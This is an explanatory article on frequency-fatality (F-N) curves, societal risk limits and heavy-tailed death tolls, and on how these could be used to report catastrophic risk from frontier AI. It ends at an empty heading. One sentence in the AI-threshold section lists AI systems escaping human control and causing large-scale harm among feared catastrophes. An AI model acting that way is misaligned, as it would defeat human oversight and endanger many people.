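# Frequency-fatality curves and societal risk limits as a way to report catastrophic risk from AI

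## What an F-N curve is and how it is drawn

An F-N curve is a graph of how often accidents of different sizes happen. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the expected number of events per year that kill N or more people. Nuclear engineers developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s. British and Dutch safety regulators later used these curves to judge chemical plants, transport routes and flood defences, usually with a line on the graph to mark how much risk they would tolerate. The curve is drawn the same way for any type of accident, so it could in principle describe the catastrophes that some people fear from advanced AI.

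### Risk to one person and risk to many

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean a combination of how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. In *WASH-1400*, a short history of reactor risk assessment, Bartel (2016) credits John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan with breaking risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? One set of answers makes a scenario. For example, a tank at a chemical works ruptures about once in 10,000 years, and the gas kills 200 people.

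Individual risk is the yearly chance that a given activity kills a particular person. Around a factory, analysts usually calculate it for a place, as the chance that an accident at the plant would kill someone who stood there all year without shelter. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009) sets out this convention. The result does not depend on how many people use the place, so it is the same whether the place is an empty field or a football ground.

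Societal risk is the risk that one event kills many people, so the football ground matters a great deal. A plant can keep the individual risk low everywhere outside its fence and still threaten a crowd a kilometre away, which is why several European countries apply separate criteria to individual and societal risk. Road traffic, by contrast, poses a high individual risk but little societal risk, because crashes kill people a few at a time. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that motor vehicles killed nearly 56,000 Americans in 1969, or about one person in 4,000.

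Frequency and probability are also different quantities. A frequency is a count per unit of time and can be larger than one. A city may have 300 fires a year, for example. A probability is a chance and lies between zero and one. Writers on risk often use the words interchangeably, and the glossary of the Danish Environmental Protection Agency even defines frequency as a kind of probability. For rare events this makes little difference. If events arrive independently at an average rate of F per year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−F). When F is 0.01, the chance is 0.00995, which is almost the same, but when F is 2, the chance is only 0.86. The difference also grows over longer periods. An event with a frequency of once in 100 years is expected 0.3 times in 30 years, but the chance of it happening at least once in that time is about 26%.

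### Drawing a curve from three scenarios

Suppose only three kinds of accident at a chemical site can kill people. The numbers here are invented. A fire kills 4 people and happens 6 times in 10,000 years. An explosion kills 30 and happens 3 times in 10,000 years. A toxic cloud that drifts over the town kills 200 and happens once in 10,000 years.

The analyst sorts the scenarios by death toll, largest first, and then adds up their frequencies in that order to get a running total, F.

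| Scenario | Deaths (N) | Frequency of this scenario, per 10,000 years | Frequency of N or more deaths (F), per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic cloud | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Explosion | 30 | 3 | 4 |
| Fire | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The explosion's row has 4 in its last column because two scenarios, the explosion and the cloud, kill at least 30 people. All three scenarios kill at least 4 people.

The final step is to plot the first number column against the last. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the value by ten. Death tolls may run from one to many thousands, and frequencies from once in ten years to once in a billion years, so ordinary axes would squash nearly everything against an edge. The line is a staircase that descends to the right. It starts at 10 per 10,000 years, drops to 4 just past 4 deaths, drops to 1 just past 30 deaths, and stops at 200 deaths because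 a logarithmic axis has no zero.

The height of the line at a given death toll is the exceedance frequency for that toll, which is how often an event is expected to kill at least that many people. At N = 10 the line stands at 4 per 10,000 years, so an event that kills ten or more people is expected at this site about once every 2,500 years. At N = 100 it stands at 1 per 10,000 years. The cloud counts here because it kills more than 100 people, although no scenario kills exactly that many. The right-hand part of the graph, where events are rare and tolls very large, is the tail.

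Sources define F slightly differently. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency uses "more than N" deaths instead of "N or more". Under that definition, the invented site's F at exactly 30 deaths is 1 instead of the 4 in the table. The two definitions give different values only at the edges of the steps, but a regulator's limit may fall on an edge if it is set at a round number of deaths.

Multiplying each of the three scenarios' death tolls by its frequency and adding the results gives an average of 0.0314 deaths per year, or one death every 32 years. British practice calls this expected number of deaths per year the potential loss of life (PLL). It equals the area under the F-N curve, as two radiation-protection specialists, Beninson and Lindell, show using calculus in *Critical views on the application of some methods for evaluating accident probabilities*. Adding up the rectangles under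 the staircase also gives 0.0314. Readers can't judge this area by eye because logarithmic axes distort it.

Real studies need many more scenarios, and most of the work goes into finding the numbers. To estimate how often an accident that nobody has yet seen might happen, analysts break it into a sequence of events and multiply their probabilities. *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) explains how the US Bureau of Reclamation, which is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western states, does this for each way that a dam could fail. The Bureau multiplies the probability of the first event by the probability of the second given the first, and so on down to the breach. In the toxic cloud example, if a valve fails once in 100 years, the shut-off system then fails one time in ten, and the wind blows towards the town one time in ten, the accident would happen once in 10,000 years.

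The same leak can also kill nobody or hundreds, depending on the weather. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* calculated 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. With that many steps, the staircase looks like a smooth curve.

Where accidents are common enough, records can replace the chain. The British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), commissioned and published *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, which draws F-N curves from rail, road and air accidents between 1967 and 2001. F is the number of accidents with N or more deaths divided by the number of years covered. For example, seven accidents with ten or more deaths in 35 years would put F at 0.2 per year for N = 10. Such records have little or no data in the tail, because the largest accidents may not have happened yet.

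### Cumulative curves and plots of single scenarios

Dam engineers use a lowercase f for a similar-looking graph, the f-N plot, which shows each scenario as a separate point at its own death toll and frequency and doesn't add the frequencies together. People confuse the two graphs often enough that Margo, of the US Army Corps of Engineers, devoted a webinar, *What the f-N?*, to the differences.

Adding the frequencies together matters most when someone draws a limit on the graph. Suppose a plant has twenty separate ways of killing 50 people, each with a frequency of once in 100,000 years, and a rule says that accidents of this size may happen no more than once in 10,000 years. Plotted as single points, all twenty pass, each at a tenth of the allowed frequency. Together they have a frequency of once in 5,000 years, so the plant fails. An analyst could also lower any single point by splitting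 one scenario into several narrower ones (pipe rupture in summer, pipe rupture in winter), although the plant would be as dangerous as before. Dividing the scenarios differently doesn't change the cumulative curve as long as the death tolls stay the same, which is a strong reason to prefer it for any comparison with a limit.

Beninson and Lindell offer a fix for the point-by-point method when the number of possible events is known. If a limit on the average toll is meant to cover n events, and each event stays below one nth of that limit, the total is certainly acceptable. If some points fall between this stricter line and the original one, the graph can't show whether the total is acceptable, and the analyst has to add up the average tolls of all the events.

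### The curve and the limit line

An F-N curve is an estimate that better data should improve, while a limit line is a judgement about how much risk people should have to accept, which accident data alone cannot determine. The *Reactor Safety Study* contains curves but deliberately omits a limit line. The NRC wrote that it had made "no judgment on the acceptability of nuclear risks", and that a broader part of society than the study's participants should make that judgement.

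An anchor point and a slope define a straight limit line. The anchor point is one combination of death toll and frequency that the line passes through. The slope sets how fast the tolerated frequency falls as deaths rise. With a slope of −1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, and with a slope of −2 it must be a hundred times rarer. Regulators choose the steeper slope because of scale aversion, the view that one event with 100 deaths is worse than 100 events with one death each.

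The Danish Environmental Protection Agency compared practice across several European countries and found rough agreement on a limit line with a slope of −2 that passes through one death at a frequency of once in 1,000 years. That line allows accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, and accidents with 100 or more once in ten million. The invented chemical site would fail this limit, because its curve lies 40 times above the line at ten deaths and 1,000 times above it at 100.

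Many regulators may still require an operator whose risk is below the line to reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Somebody also has to choose a cut-off, the largest death toll that the curve, the line or the average will count. Without one, a line with a slope of −1 has an infinite area beneath it, which represents an infinite number of expected deaths.

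### Farmer's line and the Reactor Safety Study

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety specialist, proposed the first well-known limit line in a paper for a 1967 symposium of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He wanted a rule for deciding where to build reactors. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent's *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, Farmer proposed that engineers estimate the probabilities of reactor accidents and keep each reactor below 0.01 premature deaths per year. He also drew a line on a graph to judge particular accidents.

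The horizontal axis of that graph showed the quantity of radioactive iodine-131 released, in curies, rather than the number of deaths. The death toll at a real site also depended on how many people lived nearby, so it had to be calculated separately. The line had a slope of −1.5, so a release ten times larger was tolerable at roughly a thirtieth of the frequency. Later British papers redrew the line with a slope of −1.

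Experts disagreed for nearly twenty years about what the vertical axis of Farmer's graph meant. David Okrent, an American reactor safety expert, took the line as a test for one accident sequence at a time. In a letter to a nuclear engineering journal, *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation*, Okrent (1975) objected to colleagues who had calculated a reactor's total risk from the area under the line, because the true total is higher than that area if enough accident sequences lie close to the line. Beninson and Lindell thought that for a whole reactor the line made sense only as a cumulative curve, and then saw no obvious reason for a slope of −1. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) concluded that it was neither of these, and classed it as a probability density, a curve whose height gives the probability per unit of release. To be usable as a rule, a limit line must state whether it applies to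 single scenarios or to their running total.

The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) used the cumulative form. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the work, which Bartel describes as the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment. For a single plant, the NRC put the yearly probability of an accident with 10 or more deaths at 1 in 3 million, with 100 or more at 1 in 10 million, and with 1,000 or more at 1 in 100 million. The published graphs showed 100 plants together, the number Rasmussen's team expected to be running in the United States by about 1980, so every frequency on them is 100 times higher than for a single plant. A curve's unit of account is what it describes, in this case one plant or 100.

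On the same axes the team drew curves for other American hazards. Some of the figures behind them:

| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft crash | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
| Explosion | once in 16 years | once in 120 years |
| Hurricane | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
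| Meteorite impact | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at one of 100 nuclear plants | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |

Aircraft crashes with at least 100 deaths are eight times as frequent as explosions with at least 100, but explosions with at least 1,000 deaths are about seventeen times as frequent as crashes with at least 1,000. The two curves cross somewhere between those points, so which hazard is worse depends on the death toll being considered.

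The reactor curve looks reassuring, but critics quickly attacked it, and the NRC eventually disavowed the study's executive summary, which had passed over the uncertainty in its numbers, according to the NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study*. The graphs also counted only deaths soon after an accident, because comparable figures for delayed deaths did not exist for the other hazards. The choice of which deaths to count in N can move a curve a long way sideways. For a reactor accident with a yearly chance of one in a million, the curve shows fewer than ten deaths. Elsewhere in the same summary, the NRC estimated that an accident of that likelihood would cause 170 latent cancers a year, with most of the cases spread over a few decades.

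### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds for AI

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. People worry that these models could lead to catastrophes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists obtaining a biological weapon with a model's help, and AI systems escaping human control and doing large-scale harm on their own. When Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), all three developers had published policies based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a defined level of ability, such as being able to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, and a developer whose model reaches it must add safeguards before going ahead. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example,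 failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues found no AI company with a clear risk threshold. They consider risk thresholds sounder in principle, since a capability is only a stand-in for the harm it might lead to, but they judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable in 2024 to decide whether a model should be released. They recommended setting risk thresholds first and then using risk models, which trace the paths from a model's capabilities to actual harm, to set the capability thresholds. A limit line on an F-N graph is a risk threshold with a tolerated frequency for every death toll, and a developer could check a model against it only after somebody had estimated the model's curve.

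## What the curve shows that an expected death toll hides

### From the curve to the average

Because expected fatalities equal the area under an F-N curve, adding up the curve's heights at one death, two deaths, three deaths and so on gives the average:

expected fatalities = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

An accident that kills five people illustrates why. It kills at least one person, at least two, and so on up to five, so its frequency is included in F(1) through F(5) and in no other values of F. The sum therefore counts its frequency five times, once for each death.

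TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a page from an online engineering textbook, gives an example with two possible accidents. One kills 10 people and has a yearly probability of 1 in 100. The other kills 100 and has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. The curve shows the yearly probability of at least N deaths, which is 0.011 for each N from 1 to 10 and 0.001 for each N from 11 to 100. Adding these values gives 0.11 + 0.09, or 0.2 expected deaths a year.

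The F-N curve can't be recovered from the average. An average of 0.2 deaths a year also fits a site that kills one person every five years, a site that kills 2,000 people once in 10,000 years, and many mixtures of small and large accidents. Reporting only the average doesn't save much work either. London Reconnections' *Transport vs other catastrophic risks* describes a full F-N curve as very expensive to produce, but an average that includes the rare accidents needs the same estimates, so anyone who can calculate it scenario by scenario can also draw the curve.

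### Two developers with the same average

Suppose two AI developers each have only one way of causing deaths. Developer A's model contributes to an accident that kills 10 people about once in ten years. Developer B's model has about a one-in-a-million chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that kills a million people. Both have an expected death toll of one a year.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
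|---|---|---|
| Expected fatalities per year | 1 | 1 |
| Yearly frequency of 10 or more deaths | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| Yearly frequency of 11 or more deaths | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Yearly frequency of 1,000,000 or more deaths | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Chance of at least one event in ten years | 63% | 0.001% |

On the graph, A's curve is high and ends at ten deaths, while B's is 100,000 times lower and stays flat out to a million. A's accidents would take about a million years to kill as many people as B kills in one event.

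Suppose ten years pass and neither developer has caused a death. This is mildly reassuring about A. If the estimate of one accident in ten years is right, a decade without one has a 37% chance. If A's accidents actually averaged one a year, that chance would be about 1 in 22,000, so an observer can be fairly sure that A isn't ten times as dangerous as it claims.

The quiet decade is almost no evidence for B's estimate. It was 99.999% likely if the estimate is right, but it would still be 99% likely if the true frequency were a thousand times higher and B killed 1,000 people a year on average. After ten years without an event, the usual statistical upper limit on the frequency (at 95% confidence) is about 0.3 a year, which caps A's average at 3 deaths a year and B's at 300,000. Lowering B's cap to the one death a year that B reports would take three million years without an event. B could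 still publish the same average as A and point to the same quiet decade, and a reader who saw only those two facts would have no reason to trust one company less than the other.

### Heavy tails

Real hazards rarely come in one size. Many of them produce a few large events and a great many small ones, and a simple formula often describes the right-hand part of their curve:

F(N) = A / N^a

Here A is the yearly frequency of events with at least one death, and the exponent a sets how quickly the frequency falls as the toll rises. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with a slope of −a. Statisticians call this a power law, and they call its tail heavy when a is small, because very large events are then not much rarer than large ones. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) illustrate this with human height in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*. If the heights of Americans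 followed a power law with roughly the real average, that average would describe hardly anyone: one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

The effect of a heavy tail on expected fatalities depends on whether a is above or below 1. Each tenfold band of death tolls (1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on) has 10 times the deaths per event of the band below it, but its frequency is lower by a factor of 10^a. When a is 1, these cancel, and every band adds the same amount to expected fatalities. When a is 1.4, each band adds about 40% as much as the one below it, so the total soon levels off. When a is 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below it, so expected fatalities depend mostly on the largest events the analyst chooses to include.

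The table shows this for a hazard with one fatal event per century (A = 0.01), using cut-offs of one million deaths and 8 billion deaths (roughly everyone alive).

| Exponent a | Average deaths per year, cut-off at 1 million | Average deaths per year, cut-off at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 31 |

These figures count any event beyond the cut-off as killing exactly the cut-off number of people. Leaving those events out would lower the bottom row to 1.4 and 22, but the jump would be much the same.

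In that bottom row, moving the cut-off raises the average death toll fifteenfold, although it changes nothing that anyone is likely to experience. On this curve, events that kill more than a million people happen about once in 1.6 million years, yet they account for about 95% of the average of 31 deaths a year. Lowering the exponent a from 0.7 to 0.6 would also raise that average, from 31 to about 229.

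### The tail of terrorism

Terrorism has one of the better records for measuring a tail. Clauset and colleagues used a database of attacks worldwide from 1968 to June 2006, in which 9,101 attacks had killed at least one person. They fitted a power law to the 547 attacks with 12 or more deaths, using maximum likelihood, a method that picks the exponent under which the recorded tolls are most probable. The fitted exponent was 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06. It describes how often attacks of exactly a given size happen, whereas an F-N curve counts attacks of that size or larger. The F-N curve falls one power more slowly, so its slope is about −1.4. Published exponents can be of either kind, and mistakenly using −2.38 as the F-N slope would make a tail that might dominate the average toll appear to hardly affect it.

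Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, repeated the exercise with 13,274 deadly attacks up to 2007 and again found a slope of about −1.4, this time for attacks with ten or more deaths. With that slope, smaller attacks account for most of the average death toll. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, nearly six times as many as the next largest in the database, but that is only about 7% of all the deaths in the earlier study's data. But international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, made up 12% of the newer database and had a slope of about −0.93, which means the largest attacks dominate the average for that group.

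Clauset and Woodard also tested how well such a curve can estimate the chance of attacks larger than any in its data. They removed the New York attack, which left a bombing with about 500 deaths as the largest, and asked how likely at least one attack as large as New York had been between 1968 and 2007. A power law gave about 30%, or 35% when they also estimated from the data where the tail begins. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, gave 11%. A third formula, the stretched exponential, gave 19%. All of them fitted the recorded attacks acceptably, and it was not possible to tell from the data which was right, although the 2007 study had rejected the log-normal. So at five or six times the largest toll in the data, estimates from reasonable curves differ by a factor of about three. The gap would be wider for even larger tolls, since the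 log-normal keeps bending downwards and the power law doesn't.

A comment, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), gives a historical reason for caution. A forecaster in 1864 who relied only on the record would have expected no American president to die by violence in office over the next 40 years. Assassins killed three, beginning with Lincoln the following year. Clauset and Woodard reply in their *Rejoinder* (2014) that terrorism follows such a regular pattern across sizes that we may learn a good deal about rare large attacks from frequent small ones. Both points seem right, for different hazards. The forecaster of 1864 had no smaller events to learn from, much like an observer of Developer B, whereas there have been thousands of smaller terrorist attacks. Extrapolating from small events works if large ones have the same causes,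 and nobody yet has the data to check whether that is true for AI.

### The tail of epidemics

Epidemics have killed on a far larger scale, and their tail appears much heavier. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects estimated death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The median toll was 76,000 and the average 4.9 million.

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so an ordinary power law, which has no upper limit, can't be quite right. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale of death tolls so that the world population, 7.7 billion in 2020, corresponded to infinity. They fitted a standard tail formula, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, and converted the result back to real tolls. The fit corresponds to an exponent a of about 0.62. The average toll of these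 larger epidemics is 20.1 million under the fit, compared with 13.9 million in the record, because the fitted curve includes the possibility of epidemics worse than any so far.

Only 25 epidemics lie above the 200,000 mark, so the estimated exponent is very uncertain. The range within two standard errors is about 0.4 to 1.7, so this fit alone doesn't establish that the exponent is below 1. Cirillo and Taleb also made 10,000 copies of the data, randomly changing every death toll by up to 20% in each, and the exponent stayed below 1. This gives some assurance that errors in the records don't explain the result, but it doesn't make up for the small number of large epidemics.

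Corral made a more basic objection in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020). A log-normal distribution fits the same 72 epidemics about as well, and artificial data drawn from it pass the tests that had seemed to reveal a power law. The power law holds up against the log-normal only for the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths. The fitted exponent is 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths and rises as that minimum death toll is raised, as one would expect if the true curve bends.

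This matters in theory because a log-normal always has a finite average, while a power law with an exponent of 1 or less has one only if someone imposes a cut-off. In practice the log-normal helps less, because its average still depends mostly on a cut-off. Corral's fitted values imply an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average in the record, and more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist.

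Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a different dataset of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with known durations and death tolls for 182 of them. They stopped in 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments have cut short many later epidemics. They also fitted a generalised Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood, and got an exponent of 0.71. This exponent describes intensity, which is deaths per year divided by the world population, so it is not the slope of an F-N curve. An epidemic that kills two million people in one year is ten times as intense as one that kills two million over a decade, but the two would sit at the same place on an F-N graph. The result therefore supports a heavy tail but does not confirm Cirillo and Taleb's estimate.

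Marani and colleagues treated the shape of the tail as constant, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period. They estimate that the typical interval between epidemics as intense as the 1918 influenza was 91 years at the time and is 400 years today. A curve fitted to several centuries of events may therefore have the right slope but be too high or too low for the coming decade.

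### Whether the average is enough

Someone who judges actions only by their outcomes and values every life equally may still consider A and B equally bad, since each kills one person a year on average. Comparing individual risks supports this view. According to NTNU's *Risk Metrics*, the potential loss of life at a workplace is the number of workers times each worker's yearly chance of dying. The average death toll is therefore the sum of everyone's individual risk. If all 8 billion people are equally exposed to both developers, each person has a yearly chance of 1 in 8 billion of dying because of A and the same chance of dying because of B. Nobody has a selfish reason to prefer one to the other, so it isn't obvious whose interests society would serve by preferring one.

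Many risk analysts have taken roughly this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the use of "risk" to mean expected deaths back to the *Reactor Safety Study*, and notes that some analysts regard it as the only correct use of the word. The British regulator has since turned towards expected fatalities. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates a well-known 1997 argument for choosing the option that minimises "expected disutility, that is average harm" instead of comparing a curve with a limit line.

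Disutility need not be proportional to deaths. Someone who thinks a million deaths at once is more than a million times as bad as one death can include that in the disutility and then take the average as usual. To do so, they need the frequency of each death toll, which the curve shows and which can't be recovered from expected fatalities alone. Expected fatalities are enough only for readers who think disutility is proportional to deaths, so a company that publishes nothing else has made that value judgment for all its readers.

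In 2002 Hirst and Carter proposed a method for HSE that gives large accidents more weight. They complained that expected fatalities leave out the contrast between society's strong reaction to major accidents and its "quiet tolerance of the many small accidents", so they raised each death toll to the power of 1.4 before averaging. Under that rule B scores 100 times worse than A. With a power of 2, which also appears in the literature, B scores 100,000 times worse. A limit line with a slope of −2 has the same effect as a power of 2, since B would exceed it by 100,000 times as much as A.

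Hirst and Carter chose 1.4 because it multiplied the score of most sites by between 1 and 10, which they thought reasonable. The economist Michael Spackman, whose review for HSE appears in Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007), *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, objected that they had no evidence of what the public wanted. Large accidents attract more press coverage and criticism, but Spackman thought it unclear what policy should follow from that. In a House of Lords debate in 2003, one member recalled asking a minister why a death counted for more when many people died together. He was told that ministers disliked the publicity, which the member called about the worst possible reason. The government replied that someone who has lost a loved one doesn't care whether it happened on the road, on the railway or in the air. Momal, in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, questioned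 a panel of nuclear safety professionals and found that their answers tended to support Farmer's aversion to large accidents, but their views may differ from the public's.

The evidence that people want scale aversion is weak, and the
numbers attached to it have even less support. A better reason to treat B differently is that some losses are irreversible. After A's first accident, a regulator can suspend the model, which may prevent the remaining accidents. B's first event kills a million people before anyone has had a chance to learn from an accident. An event at the far end of the curve would leave nobody alive to learn from it, and the loss would include everyone who might have been born later. A consequentialist can consistently add those future people to the sum, but doing so concedes that deaths per year was the wrong quantity to average and that tolls near the whole population need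 separate treatment. Whether a given hazard could kill that many people is a separate question. Cirillo and Taleb call pandemics a potentially existential risk, although the deadliest in their record killed a number of people equal to about 2% of today's population.

The third difficulty doesn't depend on anyone's values. With a heavy tail, most of the average comes from events that have never happened, so the average depends heavily on the worst estimates in the analysis. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb concludes that people should not base risk management on the expected average when the exponent is below 1. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) makes the same criticism of forecasts that reduced the COVID-19 pandemic to one number. This criticism goes a little too far, because people still have to make decisions, and ignoring the tail is also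 a decision. An F-N curve includes the same bad estimates, but they stay in its tail, so a reader can see which part of the curve is based on records and which on guesswork.

In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to judging risks by probability-weighted averages mainly because they leave out consent, fairness and who is imposing the risk on whom, and an F-N curve leaves those out as well. But Hansson also points out that, for a complex technology, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Developer B's analysts have made a serious mistake and that the catastrophe would really happen once in 1,000 years. B's average then rises from 1 death a year to 11, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. A consequentialist would be right to call 11 the correct average, but someone who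 had seen only the original figure of 1 would not know that it depended on a single frequency that no one could check. The same thousandfold mistake about A would mean two accidents a week, and people would notice within a month.

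## The British limit and what became of it

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has used both F-N curves and expected fatalities to judge British chemical sites. In 2001 it published a limit for a single point on the F-N graph. About a decade later it was telling its inspectors to use expected fatalities instead. Neither measure has had the force of law, and HSE has since withdrawn the instructions that connected them.

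### Canvey Island and the limit of 2001

Canvey Island lies in the Thames estuary, near a cluster of oil, gas and chemical installations. HSE studied how a major accident at these sites could affect people living nearby, and reported in 1978 and 1981. According to HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged that the risk, after some improvements, was just tolerable.

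HSE based a general criterion on that judgement. Under it, the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if a single accident killing 50 or more people is estimated to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. For other death tolls, HSE only referred readers to a separate report on ways to extrapolate.

The figure reflects the risk that one government was willing to accept in one place. That gives it more democratic legitimacy than most numbers in risk analysis. But it is a weak basis for a national rule, because ministers were deciding about installations that already existed. They were also judging a whole cluster of installations, whereas the criterion applies separately to each "single major industrial activity". HSE's examples include everything that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

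The criterion does not limit the number of such activities. Britain had about 1,400 major chemical and fuel sites in 2009, according to *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009), a paper from inside HSE. If every site were exactly at the limit, the country could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about every three and a half years.

HSE warned that the criterion applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also described its numerical criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and said some were under review. An AI developer who adopted the figure of once in 5,000 years would be applying it to something much less like the Canvey Island installations than a dam is.

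### Tolerable risks and the ALARP test

The criterion marks one boundary in a scheme with three regions, which HSE first published for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended to all its work. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity has to change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask for further action to reduce them. People put up with risks in the middle region for benefits such as jobs or electricity, on condition that the operator keeps the risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE calls these risks tolerable, and stresses that this does not mean acceptable.

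For individual risk, HSE gave figures for both boundaries. The upper boundary is a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and the lower is 1 in a million for both. HSE admitted that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in construction, the yearly chance of death in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. For societal risk, HSE gave only the upper boundary, and only for accidents with 50 or more deaths.

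Few activities reach the top region, so in practice regulators rely mostly on the ALARP test. It applies to chemical sites through the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), which require operators to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. HSE interprets this as a duty to reduce risk until it is ALARP.

*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's instruction to inspectors in its Hazardous Installations Directorate (HID), explains how to apply the test. The operator must at least follow established good practice. Where that isn't enough, the operator must consider every further way of reducing the risk and adopt each one unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Inspectors can check this by calculating the proportion factor, which is a measure's cost per death prevented divided by the official value of preventing a death. For a risk just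 above the broadly acceptable region, an operator can refuse a measure only if its factor is higher than 1, or possibly 2. At the upper boundary the factor must be higher than 10, and between the two the threshold is a matter of professional judgement.

At the invented chemical site, the toxic cloud kills 200 people once in 10,000 years. A better shut-off system that halved this frequency would prevent an average of 0.01 deaths a year, or 0.2 deaths over 20 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* puts the value of preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is worth about £330,000. If the system costs £1 million, its proportion factor is about 3. An operator close to the upper boundary would have to install it, while one close to the lower boundary could probably refuse.

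The answer is only as reliable as the estimated frequency of the cloud, and HSE told inspectors that such estimates can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. In this example, an error of up to a factor of ten in either direction means the true proportion factor could be anywhere between 0.3 and 30. HSE therefore advised that when the uncertainty is large, or the worst case would threaten many people, the operator should adopt any measure that looks reasonable on its face.

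### How one point became a line

A limit at one death toll leaves gaps. A plant that killed 49 people every year would satisfy the 2001 criterion, although it would surely fail on individual risk. A plant where an accident killed 5,000 people once in 6,000 years would also satisfy the criterion. Inspectors needed a limit for other death tolls, so HID drew one, which it kept for internal use. According to minutes kept by UKOPA (2007), the association of British onshore pipeline operators, HSE said at a meeting in March 2007 that its only formally declared policy on F-N curves was the one point in the 2001 criterion.

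HSE told its inspectors to assume that the point lies on a line with a slope of −1. On such a line, deaths multiplied by frequency always give the same number, in this case 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. The limit is therefore

F = 0.01/N

which allows the following frequencies:

| Deaths (N) | Highest tolerable frequency of N or more deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | once in 100 years |
| 10 | once in 1,000 years |
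| 50 | once in 5,000 years |
| 100 | once in 10,000 years |
| 1,000 | once in 100,000 years |

The argument for this slope is weak. HSE wrote that its risk policy unit had confirmed it, and added in a footnote that past accidents support F-N plots with a slope of −1. The accident record is a good reason to use that slope when estimating a site's curve, but not when setting the limit, because the past frequency of large accidents relative to small ones doesn't determine how rare large accidents should be.

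A line with a slope of −2 through the same point would be 20 times stricter for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths, but 50 times more lenient for accidents with one or more. Even at 50 deaths, the British limit is lenient by European standards. The line that the Danish Environmental Protection Agency found typical of several countries would allow such an accident only once in 2.5 million years.

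In 2001 HSE had counted a whole cross-country pipeline as one activity. According to UKOPA's record of the 2007 meeting, HSE accepted the logic of applying its limit to each kilometre of pipeline, having equated a kilometre with the perimeter of a medium-sized chemical site. A 200-kilometre pipeline could then pose 200 times as much risk as under the 2001 definition and still meet the same limit.

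### From the line to a single number

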